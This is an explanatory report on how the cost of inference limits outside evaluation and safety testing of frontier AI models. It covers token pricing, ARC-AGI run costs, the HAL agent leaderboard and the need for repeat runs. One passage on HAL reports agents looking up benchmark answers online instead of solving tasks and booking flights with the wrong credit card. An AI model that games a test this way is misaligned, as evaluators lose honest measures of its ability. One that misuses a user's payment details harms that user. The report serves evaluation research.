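# How high inference cost limits external evaluation and safety research on frontier AI models

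## How running and testing a frontier model comes to cost so much

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, trained by a handful of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In external evaluation, academics, government institutes, nonprofit groups and journalists outside these companies try to establish what a model can do and how it behaves. This work overlaps with safety research, which aims to find, understand and reduce dangerous behavior in models. Safety research includes alignment research, which aims to make models pursue the goals people intended.

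Nearly all of this work requires inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Inference used to look cheap next to training, but it looks less so now because models solve harder problems when they use more computation on each one. Researchers call the computation a model uses while working on a task test-time compute. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) shortly after OpenAI's o3 model had cost thousands of dollars per task to run on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. Ord argued that a developer pays for a bigger training run once, whereas heavier inference adds to the cost of every use. A user can spend the normal amount on an easy question and a thousand times as much on a deep mathematics problem. Users with more money can therefore buy better answers, which had hardly been true of chatbots before.

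### Tokens and their price

Language models process text as tokens, each roughly a fragment of a word, and developers charge by the token. For each request, OpenAI charges one rate for input tokens, a lower rate for cached input tokens, and a higher rate for output tokens. Input is everything the model receives, including documents and the results of its tool calls. Output is everything it generates, including its reasoning before the answer. Cached input is text the model has recently processed, for which the provider can reuse stored results.

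OpenAI's current price list, *Flagship models*, puts GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, $0.40 per million cached input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same input and output prices for the rival model. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) explains that output costs more because the chips process a prompt in one parallel pass but generate output one token at a time. For each token, they must read the entire model and the growing conversation from scarce high-bandwidth memory.

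### Three ways of spending more

The simplest way to use more test-time compute is to let the model reason for longer. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same line, lists five effort settings from "low" to "max". The price per token is the same at all five, so the cost of a task depends on how many tokens the model uses. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra at each setting on its Intelligence Index, a composite of tests, and found that tasks cost an average of $0.82 at low effort and $3.26 at max.

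Models also differ a good deal in how many tokens they use. Claude Fable 5.1 had the same list price as GPT-6 Astra and earned the same score on the index, but it used 78,000 output tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000, and cost $7.63 per task, compared with Astra's $3.26. The price per million tokens is therefore a poor guide to what a test will cost. At $50 per million, Astra's output tokens cost $1.35 per task, so more than half of the $3.26 went on something else, presumably mostly input.

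A second method is to run the model many times on the same problem and keep one answer. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) describes two ways of choosing it. Majority voting selects the most frequent answer, which works for a number or a name but not for an essay or a long piece of software, where no two answers match. The other way is to have a verifier, often another model, score each candidate. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) notes that a verifier can score a whole recorded run as well as a final answer. Sixteen attempts cost about sixteen times as much as one, plus the cost of any verifier. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) also covers hybrid methods that explore several lines of reasoning in parallel and then refine or select among them.

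The third method is a longer agent run. An agent is a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In each turn, it issues a command, receives the result and decides what to do next. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5 averaged 76, 91 and 103 turns per task at its three highest effort levels, on a benchmark of long office projects. Moving from the second-highest level to max effort raised the number of turns by about an eighth and the cost per task by about a quarter, from $14.26 to $17.79, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

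The way agents use input may explain part of the cost. Oz points out in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that every turn sends the whole conversation to the model again, so the bill grows with the square of the session's length. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the transcript is 200,000 tokens long after 100 turns, but the model has processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 10.1 million tokens of input. At GPT-6.2 Astra's full input rate, that would cost about $81. Caching lowers this to about $6, including the fee for storing new text. Even then, the input for a run twice as long costs up to four times as much.

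Which method works better depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared one deep attempt with several shallower ones under the same total budget. Spreading the budget over several attempts helped most on plain question-answering tests and least where the model had to work in a persistent environment, such as a computer terminal. A tester who wants a model's best performance may therefore have to pay to try several configurations just to find the one that gives the best results.

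The highest-scoring configuration is not always the most expensive. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, Willison (2026) relayed two results for that model on the ARC-AGI 3 puzzle benchmark. It scored 62.7 percent for $26,000 with the benchmark's default harness, and 99.9 percent for $19,000 with an OpenAI harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning between requests.

### What a whole evaluation costs

The cost of an evaluation is, to a first approximation, a long multiplication:

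cost = (tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token × repeats × configurations) + grading + hardware

Attempts and repeats both mean running a task again, but for different reasons. Attempts are part of the setting under test, as when a model may try five times and submit the best result. Repeats show how much the score varies by chance. They matter because a single run can make an agent look more reliable than it is. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark on which performance can fall from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when the agent has to succeed eight times in a row. Configurations are the different models, effort levels and harnesses that the tester wants to compare.

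Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has 100 tasks, and a model uses 2 million tokens per attempt at $50 per million tokens. Each attempt costs $100, so running the benchmark once costs $10,000. Eight runs cost $80,000, and eight runs at each of three effort levels cost $240,000, if the model uses the same number of tokens at every level.

The example's price of $50 per million tokens was the actual output price of both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. But the example charges every token as output, and most of an agent's tokens are input that it has processed before. If nine tenths of the 2 million tokens were cached input at Astra's rate of $1 per million, a task would cost about $12 and the full program about $28,000. A cost estimate that ignores the mix of tokens can therefore be wrong by a factor of eight. Repeats and effort levels multiply the cost by 24 in both cases.

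Real evaluations have used larger budgets than the invented one. McFadyen and colleagues allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark, and made five attempts at each task. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, they ran six models on 100 tasks under two conditions, with a cap of 30 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt had reached the cap, the benchmark would have used 180 billion tokens. Many attempts ended sooner because, under one condition, a run stopped at the first correct answer.

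The cost of grading varies widely. A program can check whether code passes its tests for almost nothing, but PaperBench, which asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, needs a second model to grade the work against thousands of criteria. According to Hugging Face, the agent's runs with OpenAI's o1 model cost about $8,000, and grading them with a small judge model cost $1,320. With o1 as the judge, grading would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in all, about twice as much as the runs themselves.

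When the task itself requires computation, testers must also pay for hardware, and cheaper tokens don't reduce that cost. MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) for each of 75 data-science competitions, or 1,800 GPU-hours in total, in addition to the tokens. The Well, a collection of physics simulations, requires a tester to train a new model design 80 times, for 12 hours each, which costs about $2,400 in total.

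### List price and internal cost

All these figures are list prices, which is what an outsider pays. OpenAI and, according to its rate card, Anthropic charge half price for batch jobs, in which the customer submits many requests together and collects the results later. Batching suits a set of exam questions better than an agent that has to wait for each reply before its next step.

A developer that tests its own model pays for chips, electricity and staff, with no markup. It can also schedule tests for hours when customers leave machines idle. The cost per token depends heavily on how busy the chips are because, as PitchBook explains, one expensive read of the model from memory can serve many requests at once. Outsiders cannot see the utilization or the margin, so when a price falls they cannot tell whether the model has become cheaper to run or the developer has accepted less profit.

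Company accounts give a rough upper limit on what computation costs a developer. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure. That spending covers more than serving customers, so the computation behind a dollar of sales cost less than 58 cents on average. The ratio doesn't show how much less, or what the cost was for any single model. Anthropic also bought $5 billion of costly short-term computing capacity in that quarter, which suggests that it was short of chips. When chips are short, the company cannot sell the tokens it uses for internal tests, so their real cost moves toward the list price and the developer's advantage narrows.

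### What the tester wants to know

Cost affects some kinds of work more than others. Capability tests measure what a model can do at its best, for instance whether it can break into a computer network. A low score on a small token budget may only mean that the model ran out of tokens, so these tests need large budgets, or at least a capability curve, which plots the score against the compute allowed. All the cost factors multiplied above therefore apply to them in full.

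Tests of behavior measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, deceives its user or exceeds its instructions. Artificial Analysis's Safety Index, launched in December 2026, measures how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. Many tests of behavior consist of short exchanges, and a thousand-token reply costs about four cents even from GPT-6.2 Astra. Rare behaviors cost more to study because they take many runs to observe. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing something that a model does once in a thousand runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs. Those runs cost $120 with four-cent replies and about $53,000 with agent tasks at $17.79 each, so a behavior that appears only in long agent runs can be as expensive to study as any capability.

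Some safety research needs more than the model's replies. Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a network, and others train a model further to see, for example, whether a bad habit survives correction. Customers cannot buy this kind of access to the leading closed models. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning (further training) for GPT-6 Astra, and it has closed its fine-tuning service for older models to new users. Outside researchers use open-weight models instead, whose parameters anyone can download, and pay for GPU time, which Hugging Face puts at around $2.50 an hour for an H100 chip.

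People disagree about whether the cost of inference keeps outsiders from testing the strongest models and concentrates alignment research inside the companies that build them. Hugging Face's article argues that cost already limits outside testing, because academics, government institutes and journalists run out of money before they run out of technical means. Others expect the problem to pass as prices fall. They can point to Anthropic's cut from $50 to $40 per million output tokens between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, or to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which reports better results from fewer tokens. A third view is that permission matters more than money. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* recounts that independent benchmarkers could not test Claude Mythos 5 on any budget, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

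## The ARC-AGI runs that cost thousands of dollars per task

The most quoted prices for testing a frontier model come from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that began with a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a person or a machine learns something new, so the puzzles need very little prior knowledge. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes.

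The foundation, usually known as ARC Prize, is a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop started in 2024. It publishes some puzzles and withholds others. For frontier models it uses a "semi-private" set, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the companies whose models it tests.

### One run, three prices

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, OpenAI's then-unreleased reasoning model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results on 100 semi-private tasks at two sample sizes that OpenAI chose. With 6 samples per task, the model scored 75.7 percent and used 33.5 million tokens. With 1,024 samples per task, it scored 87.5 percent and used 5.7 billion tokens. Both runs used roughly 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra computation went into more attempts.

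OpenAI wasn't selling the preview, so ARC Prize had to assume a price, and it has used three different ones. It first published a cost of $6,677 for the 6-sample test on a separate set of 400 public puzzles, which Willison (2024) recorded at the time in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. That test used 111 million tokens, which implies a price of about $60 per million. ARC Prize gave no cost for the 1,024-sample test, only a note that it took roughly 172 times as much computation. Its early estimate was about $3,400 per puzzle, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. Other reports rounded this to $3,000.

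In March 2025 ARC Prize began basing its estimate on the price of o1-pro, then the most expensive model in the industry, which raised the estimate to about $30,000 per task. *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reported that Knoop considered o1-pro a closer match because of the amount of test-time compute involved. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, and its table now shows $4,560.

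Spread over 100 tasks, 5.7 billion tokens averages 57 million per task, and the cost per task depends on the assumed price per token.

| Assumed price per million tokens | 6 samples, cost per task | 1,024 samples, cost per task | 1,024 samples, all 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 (December 2024) | $20 | $3,420 | $342,000 |
| $600 (o1-pro, March 2025) | $201 | $34,200 | $3.42 million |
| $80 (o3-pro, December 2025) | $27 | $4,560 | $456,000 |

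ARC Prize appears to have missed one line when it last revised its table. The line still shows $66,772 for the 6-sample test on the public puzzles, ten times the original $6,677, which suggests that it was calculated at the o1-pro price. At $80 per million tokens, the entry would be $8,880, or about $22 per task instead of the $167 shown. The error makes public puzzles appear to cost six times as much as semi-private ones, when they cost slightly less.

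Scaling up the cost of the small test can also give the wrong figure for the large one. Willison multiplied the small test's $6,677 by 172 and got about $1.15 million for the large test on the public puzzles. That test used 9.5 billion tokens, which would cost $570,000 at the same price per token. Willison's figure is about twice as high because it doesn't account for the large test's samples being about half as long.

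The last few points were expensive at any of the three prices. Going from 6 samples to 1,024 solved about 12 more of the semi-private tasks and, at $80 per million tokens, added $453,000 to the cost, or roughly $38,000 for each additional task solved. These are all estimates of what a customer would have paid if the preview had been on sale. In spring 2025, Sherwood News noted that OpenAI had not released its own computing costs for the test.

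### The o3 that went on sale

Customers never had the chance to pay any of those prices. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was different from the preview. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model was smaller and had a different architecture. OpenAI also told ARC Prize that the product did not offer the preview's level of test-time compute. OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, but said it had not trained the released model on them directly.

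ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model did much worse, scoring 41 percent at low effort and 53 percent at medium effort on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, and it timed out or didn't respond on most of the others. It got 82 percent of those 37 right, but ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the tasks that came back first tended to be easier. Timeouts can prevent a result at the strongest settings even when the tester has the money, and in June 2026 they also kept ARC Prize from scoring Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort on ARC-AGI-2.

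The high-compute o3 run was beyond outsiders' reach because OpenAI never released the preview model it tested. The run is therefore better evidence about access than about cost, though people often cite it as proof that cost shuts outsiders out. An outsider with half a million dollars could have drawn 1,024 samples per task from the released o3, but that was a different model. ARC Prize published the prompt, attempts and results from its high-compute testing, so others could study the preview's answers but not generate new ones. A similar score later became cheap, with Claude Opus 4.8 reaching 88 percent on ARC-AGI-1 for 67 cents per task in June 2026.

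### A benchmark with a spending limit

In March 2026 ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the goal or what the controls do. Each game has several levels, and the semi-private set has 55 games.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline, and the ratio is squared. If people need 10 actions for a level and the model needs 100, the model earns 1 percent of the credit for that level.

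Games like these are expensive to run because the model has to respond again after every action. ARC Prize expected a full evaluation of a frontier model to cost tens of thousands of dollars, so it stops an agent that has used five times as many actions on a level as a typical human. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since an agent that needs more actions than that would earn at most 4 percent of the credit for the level. This seems to understate the effect, because the levels come in sequence and the later ones count for more, so an agent that runs out of actions also loses its chance at the rest of the game.

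ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* also limits spending more directly, by capping the cost of each semi-private run at $10,000. ARC Prize uses a single run rather than averaging scores across several, so its results don't show how much they would vary by chance.

In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 put the limit under pressure when it used slightly more than $10,000 on the 55 games, scoring 1.5 percent. In its X thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize promised a hard maximum per game. It had also just changed its instructions to models after noticing that GPT and Gemini models were replying with only an action, leaving themselves no notes for the next turn. But it did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. Cost thus kept an outside tester from updating its scores, even though it knew the old instructions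 had held some models back.

### Twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra

Three months later, the $10,000 limit no longer held. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 12 runs of the model on the semi-private games. In each of two harnesses, the model ran once at each of five effort settings and once with reasoning switched off. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" is the OpenAI harness, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

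| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

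The 12 runs cost $358,503 in total, about two thirds of it in the standard harness. Each run cost between $315 and $905 per game across the set's 55 games. Astra therefore did not cost thousands of dollars per task, as the o3 preview did. Its total was high because the games are long and ARC Prize tried so many configurations. A single run was still expensive compared with other benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports that it cost $3,013 to run the model on all nine benchmarks in version 4.1.1 of its Intelligence Index, less than a fifth of the cost of the cheapest ARC-AGI-3 run.

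All 12 runs exceeded the $10,000 limit, the cheapest by 73 percent. If the games cost about the same, $10,000 would have paid for 31 of the 55 games in the cheapest configuration and 11 in the most expensive. ARC Prize did not explain the exception in its post. It has since updated its testing policy to describe the two harnesses but kept the limit, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still has a note that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

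ARC Prize also didn't state who paid. The foundation calculates costs from list prices for every model, so the figures don't show what anyone actually spent. Its policy lets it accept API credits from developers if it discloses them, and in 2025 it thanked OpenAI for credits used to test o3. It made no such acknowledgment for Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize published the results on the day the model launched, so the foundation presumably had access before the public did. The runs are good evidence of what this kind of test costs at list price, but not that a small nonprofit can afford it.

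### More effort for less money

Max effort was the cheapest setting in both harnesses in the table, although more reasoning is usually assumed to cost more. In the Provider Adapter harness, the cost fell with every step up in effort, from $23,457 with no reasoning to $17,332 at max. In the standard harness, the max-effort run also had the highest score, while the run with no reasoning cost almost twice as much and scored 35.2 percent. On Artificial Analysis's index, by contrast, the same model cost about four times as much per task at max effort as at low.

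ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference, but the reason may be that every action in the games requires another model turn, which the tester pays for. A model that reasons before acting should need fewer actions, and at max effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used on average 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline. A model that can't work out how a game works keeps adding to the cost until it reaches the cutoff.

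The low-effort run in the standard harness doesn't fit this pattern. It had the worst score in the table but cost less than three of the other standard runs. Perhaps the model got stuck on early levels so often that the cutoff ended many games before they became long. The result might also be chance, since one run per configuration is too few to tell.

Because the single-run rule allowed only one run per configuration, the 99.9 percent score is no good reason to think that high effort beats max. It was the highest of six scores with the Provider Adapter, the lowest of which was 96.7 percent. Running each of the 12 configurations five times would settle such questions, at a cost of about $1.8 million. The difference between the harnesses is clear without repeat runs, because the lowest score with the Provider Adapter was 34 points above the highest score without it.

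### What the harness changed

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem about five weeks earlier. The company had looked through the logs to find out why its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored just 7.8 percent on the semi-private games. After each action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and the brief notes beside them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, and the model lost the record of its earliest moves.

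OpenAI then ran the 25 public games with a setup that retained the model's reasoning and summarized old history instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that raises its model's score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra showed the same pattern. In 167 cases where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort setting, the Provider Adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

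When OpenAI published its results, ARC Prize replied that its original standardized setup, without company-specific settings, keeps the comparison fair, The Decoder reported. The foundation also wants to know whether a model can decide for itself what is worth remembering. That is reasonable to measure, but a tester looking for dangerous capabilities needs to know how much the model can do when someone sets it up well. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

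Readers can easily mix up scores from the two setups. A comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent spread widely after the launch, though Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. TNW, which had printed the comparison, later pointed out that the like-for-like figure for Astra was 62.7 percent.

Any developer can use the features behind the Provider Adapter, as TNW notes, so the better results required no special access, and they didn't require a bigger budget either. The chipmaker Nvidia built its own harness, which took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level. An outsider who knew about the two settings could have got a far better result for $17,332 than one who didn't could get for $49,791. The gap persists in newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100 percent with the Provider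 Adapter and 70.3 percent without it, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard harness with 81.2 percent.

### What people cost

ARC Prize also paid people roughly $5 per task to try the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. At the $80 token price, the o3 preview cost about five times as much with 6 samples and about 900 times as much with 1,024.

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize paid members of the public $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. That comes to $12.78 per game attempted, or $17.78 if the person completed it. (The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the session fee as $115 to $140.) Astra cost 18 to 51 times as much per game as a successful person.

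One person would not have solved all 55 games, though. ARC Prize had ten people try each game and accepted it if at least two finished, so the claim that people can solve every game applies to the group. It may be fairer to compare Astra with the whole panel of ten, which would cost $138 to $178 per game at the $115 fee, depending on how many succeeded. The total for all 55 games would be $7,600 to $9,800, still well below the cheapest Astra run and just within ARC Prize's spending limit. That total excludes staff, the testing center and the many candidate games that ARC Prize also tested on people. However, Astra played better than most of the people did. At max effort with the Provider Adapter, it beat the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

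ARC Prize also compares energy costs. A brain running on 20 watts for 90 minutes uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, far less than the price of running the model. A human tester's pay is a better comparison for an API price, which covers chips, staff and profit as well as power.

For an outside evaluator such as ARC Prize, the more important difference is that it can pay for a human baseline once and reuse it for every later model, but has to pay for new runs with each new model. ARC Prize's *Results* has 38 entries dated between June 9 and November 20, 2026. All of them have an ARC-AGI-2 score, but only 19 have an ARC-AGI-3 score. The foundation doesn't give reasons for the gaps. Cost is unlikely to be the only one, since the models without an ARC-AGI-3 score include small ones such as Qwen3.8-27B as well as expensive ones such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude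 Opus 5.5.

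## The view that cost keeps outsiders from checking frontier models

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, thinks bills like ARC Prize's now determine who can judge a frontier model. Its April 2026 article on Hugging Face says that "whoever can pay for the evaluation gets to write the leaderboard" and describes the cost of evaluation as an accountability barrier.

Agents work through long tasks and their results vary from run to run, so a tester has to pay for many long runs to get a reliable score. The coalition holds that academics, journalists and small institutes can't afford this. Developers can, because even tens of thousands of dollars per benchmark is small compared with the $50 million to $100 million cost of a training run. If only developers can produce reliable scores on the most demanding tests, they end up judging their own models. Outside checks then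 become partial or disappear unless someone subsidizes them.

The coalition cites a 2023 paper in *Science* by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, which found that industry's AI models were 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021, and that about 70 percent of AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Universities had already lost the ability to build the largest models, but they could still test them as long as testing was cheap.

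### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost

Much of the coalition's evidence comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) aims to make agent tests comparable. Research teams had mostly used different harnesses, and only two of HAL's nine benchmarks had earlier results for four or more of HAL's models in the same harness.

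The HAL team wrote a common harness that logs the tokens and cost of every model call and runs tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours. The team then ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, scientific work and customer service, sometimes with two harnesses or two levels of reasoning effort. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

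The team also used a language model to search the agents' logs and found problems that didn't show in the scores. Some agents looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and some booked flights with the wrong credit card. The official harness for the customer-service benchmark τ-bench (TAU-bench) gave agents real test questions as worked examples, so the team had to throw out results from runs on which it had spent $1,000. A developer might find such problems too, but it has less reason to publish them.

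Costs vary widely around the average of $1.84. For most of HAL's benchmarks, the coalition took the cost of one full evaluation from the project's live leaderboard. It added estimates for tests in which the agent does machine-learning research. The last column below shows the highest cost multiplied by eight.

| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost of one evaluation | Eight evaluations at the highest cost |
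|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19–$77 | $616 |
| TAU-bench Airline | all airline customer-service tasks | $0.31–$180 | $1,440 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | reproducing the results of 45 papers | $2–$510 | $4,080 |
| SciCode | 338 scientific coding problems | $0.12–$625 | $5,000 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software issues | $4–$1,600 | $12,800 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 web tasks | $5–$1,610 | $12,880 |
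| GAIA | questions that need web search and reasoning | $7.80–$2,829 | $22,632 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 data-science competitions | about $5,500 | $44,000 |
| PaperBench | replicating 20 papers | about $9,500 | $76,000 |

The coalition points out that a GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. The PaperBench figure is for OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, so it is a poor guide to today's price. Tokens have generally become cheaper since then, but agents use more of them.

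### Why a single run is not enough

The drop on TAU-bench from 60 percent on one run to 25 percent over eight in a row shows that a single run doesn't measure how consistently an agent succeeds. If the agent had a 60 percent chance on every task, it would pass only 1.7 percent of them eight times in a row (0.6 to the eighth power). If it always passed the same 60 percent of tasks and always failed the rest, the figure would stay at 60. The actual 25 percent is in between, so the agent handles some tasks reliably and others only some of the time. A single run would give about 60 percent in all three cases, but a company that wants to deploy the agent to customers needs to know which case applies.

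Repeated runs also reduce the error in an average score. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of the 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified Mini. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is about 7 points for one run and 2.5 points for the average of eight. Two equally good agents could easily score 10 points apart after one run each, but would rarely do so after eight.

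Running every evaluation eight times would raise HAL's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. The coalition estimates that a publishable comparison of six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000. Kapoor and colleagues write that high costs forced them to rely on single runs for most evaluations, which left them with no estimate of the error.

But $320,000 is the cost of a whole leaderboard. Checking one model on all nine benchmarks would cost about $4,400 on average, or $36,000 with eight runs of each, and an outsider who doubts a single claim may need only one benchmark. ScienceAgentBench, the cheapest on HAL, averaged $13 per run, or about $104 for eight runs. Online Mind2Web, the most expensive, averaged a little over $450, or about $3,600 for eight. Many university groups could afford that. The claim that credible tests cost too much is strongest for long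 benchmarks run on the most expensive models, though those are often the runs people most want checked.

### Bills that rise while prices fall

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether falling token prices have reduced these bills. It combined token counts from Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own benchmarks, with archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, but the cost of running benchmarks on whichever model was best at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year.

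The price of inference can fall while the cost of setting a benchmark record rises. If the price falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Across all the models in the data, including those that set no record, the cost of running benchmarks held steady or rose.

The steepest of these figures are based on only seven models that set records on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and five each on the mathematics and software benchmarks. A fast-growing cost can also still be small. Among models that at some point offered the best GPQA-Diamond score for their price, the median cost of running the test was eight cents. On SWE-bench Verified, the software test, some models cost thousands of dollars to run. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that such costs strain small academic groups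 and make independent benchmarking prohibitively expensive, but they measured prices, not how those groups responded.

Artificial Analysis, which pays for such tests as a business, has seen the same rise in costs. In 2025, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, it had spent about $2,400 testing more than 80 ordinary models and about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 used 44 million tokens on seven benchmarks, compared with 5.5 million for GPT-4o. The Decoder reported the company's later bill for GPT-5.2 and, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more*, the bills for two Claude models.

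| Model | Tests | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | seven benchmarks | $109 |
| o1 | seven benchmarks | $2,767 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh effort) | Intelligence Index 4.0 | $2,322 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max effort) | ten benchmarks, June 2026 | $4,970 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ten benchmarks, June 2026 | $9,940 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max effort) | Intelligence Index 4.1.1 | $3,013 |

The tests changed over time, so the table shows what a tester had to pay at each point, not a pure price trend. The two June 2026 totals may also be too high, because Artificial Analysis didn't start accounting for cheaper cached input until a week later. Even so, the company's co-founder George Cameron thought the bills had grown a lot. In a June 2026 talk, Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, he said that running the index on a frontier model cost over $4,000 and doubted that the company could have afforded that when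 it started.

The cost of testing a model depends on both the number of tokens it uses and the price per token, so increases in the two multiply. The Decoder's *Gemini Flash 2.5 becomes 150 times more expensive for reasoning tasks* reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about 150 times as much to test as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The newer model used 17 times as many tokens, and Google charged $3.50 per million output tokens for reasoning, compared with $0.40 for the older model.

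A price cut doesn't always lower the total cost of running a model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it cut the price of cached input by 75 percent, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model cost $3.76 per task at max effort, 20 percent more than Fable 5. Fable 5.1 produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5.

Harder tests then raised the cost again. At xhigh effort, one step below max, Fable 5.1 cost $2.72 per task at its launch in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* now lists the cost as $10.85 per task on version 5.0 of the index. The list price hasn't changed, so the increase presumably comes from the new tests, on which the model also scores 15 points lower. Testers have little choice about such changes. In June, Artificial Analysis had dropped one benchmark because it no longer separated the leading models, and had raised the limit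 on another from 100 turns to 250.

In TechCrunch's report on the 2025 bills, Ross Taylor, who runs the AI company General Reasoning, worried that developers would publish scores that took far more computation than academics could buy, so that nobody could replicate them. His concern is narrower than the coalition's but harder to answer. Outsiders can rank models using cheap settings for all of them, but to check a developer's score they have to use the developer's settings, whatever they cost.

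### Whether the expensive runs are worth buying

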